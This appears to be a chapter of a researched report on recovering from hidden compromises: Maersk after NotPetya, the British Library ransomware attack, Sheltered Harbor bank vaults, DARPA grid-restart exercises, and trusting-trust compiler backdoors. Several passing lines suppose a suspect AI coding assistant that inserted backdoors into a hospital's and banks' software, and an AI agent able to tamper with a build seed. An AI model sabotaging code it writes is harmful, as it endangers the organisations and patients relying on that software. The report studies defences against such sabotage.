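Critics focused on SolarWinds' pre-attack security. The Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* faulted the company for using an insecure file-transfer method and exposing passwords publicly, but added that nobody knew whether the intruder had exploited either. It also argued that hardening a build system would never be enough and that only verified reproducible builds offered strong protection. SolarWinds maintains that its old design was common in the industry. Its new design largely follows the Linux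 Foundation's advice.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023. SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) accused them of defrauding investors by overstating how good the company's security was. The two sides later agreed to end the case, as Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025) reports, so the charges never went to trial.

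## Maersk, 2017, and the British Library, 2023: rebuilding from what survived

After the SolarWinds attack, government agencies had to decide which working computers to give up. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, and the British Library, the UK's national library, didn't have that choice because attackers had destroyed much of what they ran. Like them, an organisation that rejected everything made since a cut-off date would have to rebuild from older copies, new machines and whatever its staff remembered. Maersk had its main systems back within weeks, while the Library was still restoring services more than two years after its attack.

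### How NotPetya crossed Maersk's network

NotPetya was destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. The US, UK and three allied governments later blamed the Russian military. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had given victims no way to pay or to recover their files (Wesley, Dau and Roth, *Cyberattack*, 2019). Like the SolarWinds backdoor, NotPetya arrived through an update to legitimate software, MEDoc, which companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. A server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the update on 22 June, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), and the attack began five days later.

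The day before the attack, an administrator logged on to that server to inventory it. This left behind login details that NotPetya could steal and use elsewhere, and the administrator's account had access to the whole network. Maersk had installed Microsoft's fix for one of the flaws that NotPetya exploited, but the fix could not stop malware that had a valid administrator's login. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, told a 2019 conference that NotPetya had infected 55,000 PCs and other user devices within seven minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. He guessed that it would have reached just 400 or 500 machines if Maersk had granted administrator rights only for limited periods.

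At Maersk, NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers. All 1,200 applications became inaccessible, and Banks counted about 1,000 of them as destroyed. Email and office phones also failed, so staff used WhatsApp and their own phones.

Microsoft broke the encryption, but only for one computer at a time. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, a single machine required 22,000 hours of computing. Even with every key, Maersk would have had to check each computer for tampering before using it again. It decided to wipe the machines and install a new version of Windows instead of waiting for antivirus companies to find a way to clean them. Banks thinks this saved eight to ten days.

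### 150 copies of the directory, all online

Wesley and colleagues report that Maersk backed up its data every few days and kept the backups offline in several places. But it had no planned offline copy of its Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who may log in to what.

When an employee of a company like Maersk opens a shared file or starts an application, the server holding it has to check who the person is and what they may use. It does this through a *domain controller*, a machine that holds a copy of the company's directory of accounts and permissions. If Maersk's engineers had restored a file server without the directory, the server could not have identified its users. Pawel Szczecki, whose company supported Maersk's systems, told sources cited by Wesley and colleagues that restoring the directory was "the first step towards switching back to automated operations". If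 the engineers could not restore it, they would have had to re-create the accounts and permissions of a company with about 120,000 employees.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers. If one broke down or was lost in an office fire, engineers could restore it from any of the others. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. The copies gave no protection against NotPetya because they were all on the network it was spreading through.

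### The copy that had no power

Maersk staff called one site after another looking for a domain controller that NotPetya had not infected. They found one that a power cut had taken offline before the malware reached it.

Andy Greenberg, a journalist who investigated the attack, told Darknet Diaries that the machine was in Ghana. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data to Maersk's recovery centre in Maidenhead, near London, and the Ghanaian staff did not have the visas to take it themselves. They flew to Nigeria and handed it to colleagues from London, who carried it back. Wesley and colleagues also place the machine in Ghana, but they used only published sources, so their account may not be independent.

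Two Maersk executives place the surviving copy in Lagos, Nigeria. Andy Powell, the company's head of security, describes buying the server a first-class seat on the next flight, in The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Banks recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that the company jet collected the drive and the local administrator. The handover that Greenberg describes could explain why the executives mention Nigeria, but the accounts still conflict. In all of them, the copy survived because of a power cut.

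The executives also differ on how much the copy mattered. Powell says in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that it was the only reason Maersk could recover, and that the company at one point faced "an extinction-level event". Banks estimates that the copy saved up to four weeks. His estimate is easier to believe, since Maersk could presumably have built a new directory by hand. But four more weeks without one might have driven away many customers.

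This machine served as a golden copy only because NotPetya caused obvious damage quickly. Banks puts the power cut at 48 hours, so the directory on the drive was at most a few days old and would have included any account an intruder created the week before. If the attackers had stayed hidden for over a year, as the SolarWinds attackers did, a copy that recent would have been as compromised as the other 149. Powell now argues for keeping offline copies deliberately and testing that they work.

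### Nine days, four weeks or three months

The best-known figure for Maersk's recovery, ten days, comes from the chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. According to Ti Insight, he told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in that time.

Banks described a slower recovery, in more detail, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. In the first three days, Maersk designed its new Windows installation and retrieved the copy of the directory. Between the fourth and ninth days, it rebuilt the directory and set up 2,000 laptops. All the global applications were back in two weeks and all the laptops in four. On this account, Maersk had replaced only about one in 25 of its destroyed laptops by the ninth day, so Snabe's figure of ten days can apply to the core of the network but not to the 45,000 PCs.

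Press coverage at the time was even more optimistic. Smith (2017), in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, reported on 3 July that all of Maersk's systems were running, although the company's statement mentioned only "key applications". Those applications reopened before engineers had finished rebuilding the directory, possibly because Maersk's Linux machines and mainframes had not been infected.

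Four weeks after the attack, Maersk told customers in a letter, reprinted by Wesley and colleagues, that its website was fully working but some local invoicing systems were not. Deloitte, the consultancy that helped run the recovery, says rebuilding core systems took five weeks, including more than 60,000 laptop installations. Banks said in 2025 that the whole business took three months to come back.

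Maersk could move this fast because it had a lot of help. Banks recalls 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joining his own team of 2,000. Maersk also trained sales and support staff to install the new version of Windows, which left the specialists free for harder work. The company wanted to send the installation to its offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough, so its partners sent the files over their own networks and copied them onto sticks locally.

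### Moving containers by hand

Meanwhile, ships kept arriving. Greenberg says that the attack shut down 17 of Maersk's port terminals, from Los Angeles to Mumbai, and that staff did not know what was on the ships or how to unload them. Lorries queued for miles outside the gates. Maersk's port operator said on 2 July that all its terminals were working again, according to Fortune (2017), but much of the work was still manual. Staff checked the contents of containers in person and were particularly worried about urgent medicines. Customers who stayed with Maersk often had to stick handwritten notes on packages and track them in spreadsheets.

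Snabe told the Davos audience that volume fell by only 20% and that people handled the remaining 80% manually. Banks also credits the port authorities, which let Maersk move goods without customs clearance for four weeks and file the paperwork afterwards. He says 95% of containers arrived on time as a result. The authorities agreed because Maersk had been open about the attack. A company that could not explain what was wrong with its systems, or did not yet know, might not get the same treatment.

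The published costs vary widely. Shepherd, in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, gives a loss of $250 million to $300 million. Idaho National Laboratory cites Banks's 2019 figure of $350 million, including $30 million for recovery. In 2025 Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. The earlier totals are probably more reliable, because they date from nearer the event and are closer to each other. But $30 million for recovery looks too low, since it would cover only $3,000 for each of the 10,000 outside workers even if none of it were spent on laptops.

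### The Library had its data and nowhere to put it

At 7.35 am on Saturday 28 October 2023, a member of the British Library's technology team could not get into the network. A criminal gang, Rhysida, had copied about 600 gigabytes of files, then encrypted some of the Library's servers and destroyed others. The Library refused to pay a ransom. In March 2024 it published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack*.

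Investigators think the gang probably used stolen or guessed login details to get in through a server that outside contractors and technical staff used for remote work. The server required only a password, with no second proof of identity. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the lack of a second check on an administrator's account made the attack worse.

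The Library had a warning two days beforehand, when its monitoring system blocked suspicious activity. Staff examined the logs, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account. The gang later deleted logs and wrecked servers to hide what it had done, so investigators could establish only that it had probably been inside for at least three days. A victim that doesn't know when the intruders got in has to decide how far back to go for a safe backup.

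The damage at the Library was almost the reverse of Maersk's. Newer security software protected its laptops and desktops, but the older software on its servers failed. Email, finance and payroll ran on outside companies' cloud services and kept working largely as normal, but the systems that managed the collections were on the Library's own servers.

In December, the Library confirmed that it had untouched backups of its digital collections, their catalogue records, and other corporate data. It could not use them yet because it no longer had working servers to restore them to. The Library had approved and bought new equipment before the attack, which should have given it a head start, but it still did not expect the new infrastructure to be ready until mid-April 2024. It could begin restoring systems and data only after that, in stages, once it had checked that each set of data was intact.

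### Software that could not come back

New servers solved only part of the problem, because the Library could not restore its main software systems in their old form. It named its reliance on old technology as the biggest reason recovery would take so long.

Some programs were no longer available because their makers had stopped supporting them. Others would not run on modern servers or were incompatible with the security controls the Library was adding. A backup of a database is little use without a program that can read it, so for each old system the Library had to find a newer version, modify what it had, or replace the system and move the data across. Canonical could rebuild Ubuntu's packages in 2024 because it had the source code for all of them, but an organisation that buys finished programs depends on the maker still being willing and able to supply them.

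The most serious loss was the *library services platform*, the central system behind cataloguing, loans to other libraries and access to the collections. It also received the electronic publications that British publishers must deposit by law. The Library already knew the platform was out of date. Its board had approved a programme to replace it in 2022, and that work was under way when the gang attacked.

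Much of the old software had survived because the Library kept taking on new duties. Parliament created it in 1972 by merging several institutions with different collections and ways of working. From 2013, it also had to collect websites, e-books and electronic journals. It paid for the necessary systems from its core budget and kept some older programs longer than it had intended.

Restoring the old programs on an old-style network, where possible, might have brought some services back sooner, but it would also have brought back the weaknesses that had helped the gang. The hospital with the suspect coding assistant would face a similar choice about whether to restore its August program, which still has its old security holes.

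Even undamaged books became unavailable. Large parts of the printed collection are in automated stores at Boston Spa in Yorkshire, and in March 2024 nobody could get at them. Publishers kept sending new books, but staff could not register or shelve them.

### More than two years of returning services

The Library's buildings stayed open throughout, and its exhibitions beat their targets. Research services came back much more slowly.

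| Date | What researchers could use |
|---|---|
| November–December 2023 | Reading rooms open, with severely restricted services |
| 15 January 2024 | A searchable main catalogue, with staff handling orders manually |
| March 2024 | About half the physical collection by volume; no electronic journals, databases or online theses |
| October 2024 | All the printed collections that had been available before the attack |
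| November 2025 | More than 3,000 digitised manuscripts on the new website; no ordinary access yet to electronic journals and databases |

The October 2024 entry comes from Fine Books Magazine's *British Library Cyber Attack* (2024) and the last from the British Library's *Restoring our services* (2025). In that update, the Library planned to open a new catalogue on 15 December 2025, where readers could search, order items and track their orders in one place. Electronic journals and databases would return in stages from then. In early 2026, the Library expected to restore the e-books and journals deposited before the attack, along with a searchable theses service that could not yet supply files. The Library's undated status page, *Cyber-attack recovery update*, still describes the restoration as unfinished.

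The Library's forecasts were consistently too optimistic. When the catalogue returned, *British Library begins restoring digital services after cyber-attack* (Sherwood, 2024) reported that full recovery could take until the end of that year. In July 2024 the Library aimed to restore its digital collections, including the deposited e-books and journals, by September (ISSN International Centre, *The British Library is restoring services*, 2024). Sixteen months later, readers were still waiting for the e-books and journals. By then, the 18 months the Library had planned for building its new infrastructure and permanent systems had also passed.

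The Library's costs are harder to establish than Maersk's. In March 2024 it was still working them out. Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) puts them at more than ten times the ransom demand, though Databarracks sells recovery services. Any total would also include improvements the Library would have bought anyway, because after the attack it brought forward much of the spending it had already planned on secure infrastructure and replacing old systems.

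### What has to come back first

Both recoveries followed a *dependency order*, meaning that engineers could restore a system only after restoring whatever it relied on. To reopen an application, Maersk needed a clean machine, a working network and usually the directory, which handled logins. The order had little to do with how urgently the business needed each system. The ports wanted their cargo lists on the first day, but many of Maersk's best engineers had to spend more than a week on the directory. Ubuntu's developers likewise had to rebuild the compiler before the programs people use.

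Some of the systems Maersk needed for its recovery were themselves down. The index of its backups was on an infected server, so engineers had intact backups but no list of what was in them. The recovery team needed contact details from a personnel database to reach the people who could restore the phones and email, but that database was down too. On the first day, Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper.

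Identity systems also belong near the start of a recovery for security reasons. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that anyone who controls Active Directory has privileged access to every system it manages. If Maersk had connected tens of thousands of clean laptops to a directory where an attacker still had an administrator account, the attacker could have taken them over again. After a hidden compromise, the recovery team would have to check the accounts and permissions in the restored directory before connecting anything to it.

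However, the evidence for restoring identity systems first comes mostly from Maersk. The British Library's published account gives no sign that a lost directory delayed its recovery. The delay came first from the servers and then from the software. Each organisation has to work out its own order of recovery, and it can do that properly only while its systems are still running and staff can see how they connect.

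### Data, systems and knowledge

Maersk's chief executive said that the company lost no data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*. At most, this was true of the central systems, because employees lost anything they had saved only on their own PCs. The Library expected to recover all its data eventually. But neither organisation could work normally, because both had lost the systems that used their data.

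How quickly Maersk and the British Library replaced those systems depended on whether they could get the software again. Powell describes more than 1,000 of Maersk's applications as "totally unrecoverable", but Banks says every global application was running within two weeks. The most likely explanation is that NotPetya destroyed the installed copies and Maersk could install new ones. The Library could not install new copies of its most important programs.

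An organisation can also lose the knowledge of how its systems work, or find that it never had enough. The Library warned that its staff might not understand their many systems well enough, which could slow the rebuilding or lead to poor decisions. Its technology department had been short of people before the attack and now had to repair, replace or retire many systems at once. Maersk's engineers had lost their backup index, but they numbered 2,000 and had thousands of outsiders to help.

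A backup test that only checks whether files are readable would miss two of these three losses. The British Library's collections would have passed it. The Library could have found out in advance what the attack revealed only by giving its staff empty servers and a copy of the data and asking them to get the catalogue working.

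## Bank data vaults and a grid-restart exercise: preparing for total loss

Maersk got its directory back because a power cut had taken one copy offline. In 2015, US banks began working on a way to keep such a copy deliberately, in case they lost all their systems. It would hold their customers' accounts in a form that another firm could use. Soon afterwards DARPA, the US military's research agency, had utility crews practise restarting a small power grid while hackers attacked it, to prepare them for systems that still ran but might give false readings.

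### Copying the accounts every night

The banks' scheme, Sheltered Harbor, grew out of exercises that the US Treasury ran with financial firms. One exercise simulated the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which hackers erased the company's computers and its backups failed. Sony needed 27 days to restore basic operations, according to Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025). The firms concluded that a similar attack on even one bank could damage public confidence in the financial system.

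The banks already had backups, but many ran their main and backup systems as live duplicates. Recalde, who was Sheltered Harbor's president, warns in *The Best Defense is a Plan C* that whatever corrupts one duplicate can corrupt the other. Maersk lost nearly all of its 150 directories this way. Recalde adds that banks could once fall back on paper, because branches received printed balances every night and customers had passbooks.

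Sheltered Harbor brings back something like those nightly printouts. According to Keenan (2017), in *How ‘Sheltered Harbor’ Provides Safety from the Cyber Storm*, each bank saves its customers' accounts, their balances, and enough recent transactions to do the next day's business. Each bank keeps its own copy, so an attacker has no central store to target.

Every night, the bank exports the records in a standard format, along with a list of the files and a digital fingerprint of each. The vaulting software checks the files, compresses and encrypts them, and seals the decryption keys in a separate "secure envelope". It then copies everything to the vault. Veritas, which sells vaulting software, says the software finally reports each successful backup to a log that Sheltered Harbor monitors. This lets someone outside the bank notice if the copies stop.

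The vault has to be cut off from the bank's other systems, but the bank also has to add data to it every night. FIS's *Protect customer data against cyberattacks and natural disasters* describes writing the data to tape and locking the tape in a physical vault. Dell Technologies instead sends the data over a restricted connection and then locks the copy against deletion. A hacker cannot reach a tape on a shelf, but the isolation of an electronic vault depends on how well its connection is restricted.

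The fingerprints show that nobody has altered the records since the bank exported them, but not that the balances were correct when exported. If a tainted banking program wrote false balances, the vault would preserve them.

### Reopening on another firm's machines

A backup normally works only with the programs and database that made it. Steven Silberstein, then Sheltered Harbor's chief executive, says in American Banker's *A Customer Data Bunker that Could Survive Catastrophe* that one bank could spend weeks writing software to read another's records. With the common format, each bank writes one translation program in advance, without changing its own database. The British Library had no such format for its old systems, so it had intact data it could not use until it replaced the programs.

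Each participant also chooses a "restoration platform" beforehand, which can be another bank or a company that processes accounts for banks. After an attack, the bank first tries its ordinary recovery plan. If that takes too long, managers authorise a switch to the platform, which loads the accounts from the vault. Customers can then see their balances and withdraw at least some of their money while the bank repairs its own systems.

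Veritas (2023) gives 24 hours as the target for restoring this access. The figure is a supplier's stated aim, not a measured recovery time from a real attack. Even a slower recovery could help. Q2, another supplier, says a ransomware attack disrupted 60 credit unions with about 93,000 members, and their systems took more than two weeks to get working again.

### What the vault leaves out

The vault contains account records but none of the software that runs the bank, such as the programs that calculate interest and approve payments. It also lacks the software's settings, the staff's access rights and the bank's signing keys. American Banker reports that the scheme exists to protect customers and that a bank would need far more than this data to survive. After the switch, the bank would still face a rebuild like Maersk's, but with less pressure from customers.

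Leaving the programs out of the vault could help a bank that suspected its own software, because the restoration platform could run the accounts on different software that the suspect coding assistant might never have touched. But moving the accounts would achieve little if the platform used the same banking program, or one that the same AI model had helped write.

By June 2025, Sheltered Harbor had more than 150 participants and covered about 72% of US deposit accounts. Its checks had also become stricter. In 2017 the organisers planned to let banks vouch for themselves because small banks could not afford an outside auditor, but the American Bankers Association describes a later version of the scheme with independent audits.

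Sheltered Harbor is closing. FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down* reports that the board has approved the closure and that FS-ISAC, the parent body, will make the specification available to its own members. The announcement does not specify who, if anyone, will go on certifying vaults. Banks can keep making the copies without a certifier, but they would have less reason to trust that other banks were doing so.

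### Testing a copy before reconnecting it

Restoring a backup directly onto the everyday network risks infecting the backup or reinfecting the network. An *isolated recovery environment* is a separate set of machines, with its own network and logins, where a team can restore a copy and examine it first. Sheltered Harbor requires its recovery platforms to be in a separate security zone and to be independently validated. HPE's *Cyber vault* (2026) recommends that two people authorise any access to the vault, so that one stolen password is not enough to get in.

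The team sets up clean machines, loads the copy and compares its fingerprints with the stored ones. It scans for known malware, then starts the application and tries ordinary tasks, such as looking up an account. It connects the application to other systems only after these checks. The test would reveal a damaged file, a missing program or a forgotten dependency on the company directory, the kinds of problem that delayed recovery at Maersk and the British Library.

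These tests are much weaker against a hidden change, because a program with a backdoor can still look up accounts correctly. The recovery environment can also be compromised. If its machines install the same automatic updates as the everyday ones, they will receive the same sabotage, and if they rely on the same directory, an intruder with an administrator's account can log in. An organisation that fears a long-running compromise needs to have kept installation files for the recovery environment from before the cut-off date.

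### How long to keep a copy

Suppose an organisation makes a backup every *I* days, deletes each one after *R* days, and discovers a compromise *D* days after it began. The last clean backup dates from at most *I* days before the compromise. By the time of discovery it is therefore between *D* and *D* + *I* days old. The organisation can be sure of still having it only if

*R* ≥ *D* + *I*.

If it restores that backup, it loses between *D* and *D* + *I* days of work, except any work it can check and carry forward.

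The XZ Utils backdoor had been in Ubuntu's build system for 32 days when the release team set out its plan to delete the affected packages. With the same delay, an organisation making nightly backups would have to keep them for 33 days to still have a clean one. If it kept them for 30, its oldest backup would date from two days after the compromise began, so every backup would be tainted. It would have deleted the last clean one two or three days before finding out.

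SolarWinds learned of its backdoor almost ten months (296 days) after the intruder first inserted it. Under a 30-day rule, a company in that position would have deleted its last clean copy nearly nine months before learning of the backdoor.

| Detection delay | Backup made every | Retention needed | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 1 day | 33 days | 32–33 days |
| 32 days | 7 days | 39 days | 32–39 days |
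| 296 days | 1 day | 297 days | 296–297 days |
| 296 days | 30 days | 326 days | 296–326 days |

Keeping nearly 300 nightly copies is expensive. A cheaper plan is to keep nightly copies for about a month and one copy a month for much longer. After a long compromise, this could mean losing up to an extra month of work, which matters little when ten months are already in doubt.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows *D* in advance, and estimates of it tend to grow. SolarWinds eventually traced the intruder's first access back nearly two years, so even a year's backups would not have gone back far enough. Following the formula also guarantees only that a clean copy exists. If the attackers have deleted the logs, as they did at the British Library, the recovery team may have no way to tell which backups are clean.

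Programs and data also need different treatment. A bank can run a year-old program if it adds the missing security fixes, but year-old balances are nearly useless to its customers. The bank would want to combine last night's balances with software from before the compromise, then check the balances against records its own software had not produced, such as other banks' payment records or customers' statements. A nightly vault works well against an attack that destroys everything at once, but the old copies of the software matter more against slow tampering.

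### Starting a grid without outside power

Large power stations need electricity to start, so restarting a grid is a problem even when nobody has attacked it. Gary Seifert, an engineer quoted in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018), explains that any generator above 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to power it up. Normally that power can come from a neighbouring part of the grid.

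When the whole region has lost power, engineers have to perform a *black start*, which means restarting the grid without outside power. They start a small diesel or gas generator, use it to energise a line to one substation, and extend the line from substation to substation until it reaches a larger plant. This chain is a *crank path*. At each step they add supply and demand in small, matching amounts, because an imbalance can shut everything down again. Finally, they synchronise the separate restored areas and join them.

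Restarting the grid depends on phones and data networks, which also need electricity. Janak, Chee and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Talking After Lights Out* (2021).

A cyberattack adds the possibility that the attacker controls the equipment. DARPA's Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme assumed that hackers had compromised the utilities' networks and field equipment and were still inside. Its goal, according to Daily Energy Insider, was to restore service within seven days of a major attack. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*, Brian Lynn, a trainer at PJM, the largest US grid operator, compares the task to "repairing the damage from the hurricane while it's still on top of you". The five-year programme cost $118 million.

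### A week on Plum Island

DARPA ran seven exercises between 2017 and 2020. After holding two in laboratories, it moved the exercises to Plum Island, a government-owned island near Long Island, New York, where it could build a real grid with no connection to the public one. It put small substations in trailers and joined them with live 13,200-volt lines.

The best-documented exercise ran from 1 to 7 November 2018, with more than 100 people. In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month, long enough to drain the backup batteries at power stations and substations. Grid operators from real utilities ran two fictional ones, which a "red team" of hackers attacked. Researchers supported the operators with experimental tools. In the scenario, the energy secretary had ordered the operators to keep a derelict laboratory, Building 257, powered no matter what. The organisers put fan-driven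 inflatable figures on top of it so that everyone could see when the power failed.

Utility B started by trusting none of its computers. It sent workers to operate the switches by hand, as Ukrainian utilities had done after a cyberattack in December 2015, and got power to the building. Utility A then built a crank path to provide a second supply. By the sixth day, the crews had synchronised the two grids but were struggling to keep them stable, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. The organisers then released a data-wiping program, which forced the crews to rebuild much of their network configuration.

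On the last day, an attack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations at once. Stan McHann, a software developer in the command centre, told Newman (2018) that they had to start over. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that by that evening the crews had restored power to Building 257 but had lost Utility B.

The crews therefore met the seven-day goal, but their time is a poor guide to how long a real recovery would take. The red team made its attacks harder whenever the crews did well, and had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, wanted to find where the tools stopped working. The test grid was also tiny. At its largest, it had 17 substations and three generators, according to Red Balloon Security (2022), which took part.

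### What went wrong and what helped

Much of the trouble came from false or missing information. Attackers made closed circuit breakers appear open. In one drill they turned down the brightness of a device's screen, and crews wasted time diagnosing equipment they thought was dead. In another, they blocked the web page operators used to check their components. During the November exercise, researchers spent a whole day pursuing a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary quirk of the grid. People with good reason to suspect everything will lose time to faults no attacker caused, and a recovery team reviewing AI-written code would lose time to ordinary bugs in the same way.

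The experimental tools also had problems. Rain grounded a balloon that was supposed to detect where electricity was flowing. Some tools worked but presented results in a form operators could not easily use, and many needed help from their inventors, who had to wait an hour or two for the next ferry. In a real blackout, Defense One notes, the few available experts might take days to arrive. In one exercise, the crews restored the whole grid, but it collapsed again moments later.

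The most useful tools gave operators information that did not depend on the suspect equipment. Researchers used separate sensors to measure whether a line was live and sent the readings over a separate network, so operators could rely on a physical measurement instead of the substation's computer. The sensors also contained software, but the researchers had brought them in from outside and kept them away from the infected systems.

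Crews also learned to clean each substation of malware before connecting it to the others. Janak and colleagues designed an emergency network, PhoenixSEN, around this rule. Its weatherproof boxes would be kept in storage and taken to substations after a blackout. Each box could run phone calls and other basic services locally, and let operators inspect devices and admit them one at a time. The island exercises tested several versions of the network but not every feature. A tool for shielding a clean device from its untrusted neighbours was tried only in a laboratory, and participants replaced the network's chat program with one they already knew.

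DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) acknowledges that responders still had no good way to see what an infected grid device was doing or to repair it, because manufacturers had not built in a way to extract evidence. A research group was designing a port for that purpose. Until such ports exist, a crew can wipe, replace or work around a device, but may never learn what the attacker did to it.

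The final RADICS exercise lasted five days in October 2020 and involved three fictional utilities. This time, utility volunteers and National Guard members operated the tools themselves, which DARPA considered a main achievement.

The method only partly carries over to software. An engineer can measure whether a line is live, whatever the control computer displays. No comparable instrument exists for a program, because watching it run doesn't show what it would do if it received a particular signal. The hospital could still reconnect its systems one at a time, as the crews did, so that a mistake would affect only part of the network.

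### Exercises since 2020

When RADICS ended, Lynn worried that the participants' skills would go stale. The US Department of Energy has since taken over the island grid for exercises called Liberty Eclipse, a name it also used for its part in the 2018 event. The first full-scale one was in 2022, according to *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026). Six utilities took part in October 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. The department's *Powering Resilience* (2025) reports that the 2025 exercise had six scenarios and more than 250 participants from over 20 organisations.

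The emphasis has shifted from restarting the grid to defending it. In the exercise Huffman describes, three teams defended substations that already had power, using the tools and procedures they use at work. They practised spotting attacks, limiting the damage and recovering, but the published accounts do not describe a restart from a total blackout like the one in 2018. This probably prepares utilities better for the attacks they are likely to see than for a total loss. The US military still practises restarts. EIS Council counts five exercises in which bases disconnected from the public grid and started their own power systems, though its description does not mention hackers.

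Smaller companies are now joining the exercise. NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* announced a first week for customer-owned electricity cooperatives, from 29 September to 2 October, apparently in 2026. They have few other places to practise because, as the conference paper *Does practice make perfect?* points out, few grid operators would allow a simulated cyberattack on a system that was supplying customers.

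## Guix: rebuilding a toolchain from a few hundred bytes

A compiler turns source code into a program a machine can run. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so they compile each new version with an older one. In 1984 Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, showed how an attacker could use this to keep a backdoor in a compiler even when its source code was clean. A recovery team with such a compiler could recompile clean source code and get a tainted program every time. The developers of Guix, a version of Linux, have since found a way to build a compiler starting from a 357-byte program, which a person can check by hand.

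### How clean source code can yield a corrupted compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) built his argument in three steps. He began with the programming puzzle of writing a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry and copy any amount of extra text.

Next he showed that a compiler can hold information that no longer appears in its source code. Programmers write some invisible characters as codes, such as \v for a vertical tab. To add this code to a C compiler, a developer first puts the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler recognises \v, so the developer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. From then on, every compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, because the source no longer contains it.

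Finally, Thompson used this to hide a backdoor. He altered the C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted an extra password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted the alteration, so he added another, which took effect when the compiler compiled itself and put both alterations into the new copy. After compiling this version once, he could delete both from the source. Compiling the clean source with the corrupted compiler would still produce a corrupted compiler, as would compiling every later version in the same way.

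Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist who developed a test for compilers like Thompson's, recounts on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson's colleagues noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time they recompiled it, because of a mistake Thompson had made. They experimented with it until they broke the part that copied itself, but Thompson was never sure that they had understood what they were looking at.

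An attacker can exploit a compiler without anything as elaborate as Thompson's backdoor. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to install a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, and it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. Developers could fix this by installing the real Xcode and recompiling, but recompiling does not remove Thompson's backdoor. When Canonical rebuilt its 7,000 Ubuntu packages in 2024, it first reverted to compilers from before the XZ Utils compromise. That precaution would have failed if somebody had corrupted the compilers a year earlier.

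### One altered tool in NixOS

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary build tool that never reads source code can spread a backdoor just as well as a corrupted compiler can. For a long time before that, people could treat Thompson's attack as fragile and limited to compilers. The corrupted compiler has to recognise its own source code, so a large enough rewrite of that source could stop the backdoor from spreading.

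The researchers worked with NixOS, another version of Linux. Its developers build the whole system from a bootstrap seed, the small set of ready-made programs needed before anything can be built from source. The NixOS seed contains about twenty. The researchers altered one of these programs but none of the source code or build instructions. They then built NixOS's graphical installer, which includes a full desktop, and counted how many of its programs carried a harmless test message.

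Of the 3,791 programs that they could start from a command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip the altered tool. Every package built successfully, and NixOS's own tests of the desktop and installer found nothing wrong. The finished build environment no longer referred to the original seed, so a search for leftover seed programs would also have found nothing.

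The experiment gives a recovery team reason to check more than the compiler. It does not show that the same alteration would work on Debian or Ubuntu, which build their packages differently. It also assumed that the attacker could already change the seed. That access is hard to get, although an AI agent that maintained a project's build files might have it.

### From 357 bytes to a C compiler

A seed with more programs gives an attacker more places to hide malicious code. Guix's seed used to include a compiler, a shell and standard command-line tools, about 250 megabytes in all. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes auditing that much compiled code as "next to impossible". Guix's developers shrank the seed in stages, and in 2023 they replaced its remaining prebuilt compiler tools with a program called hex0.

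Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes out the byte that each pair stands for. Its source code is therefore a list of its own bytes, with comments explaining what each instruction does. A person can check the finished program by printing its bytes and comparing them with the list, which is 714 digits long. Guix's developers count the seed as source code because the program and its source are the same thing in different notation, whereas a reader of most compiled programs would have to work backwards from the bytes to guess at the source.

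The size depends on the processor. The 357-byte version is for 32-bit PC processors, and Guix also uses it on 64-bit PCs. Nieuwenhuizen (2022), in *GNU bug report logs*, lists a 431-byte native version for 64-bit PCs and a 526-byte version for 64-bit ARM chips.

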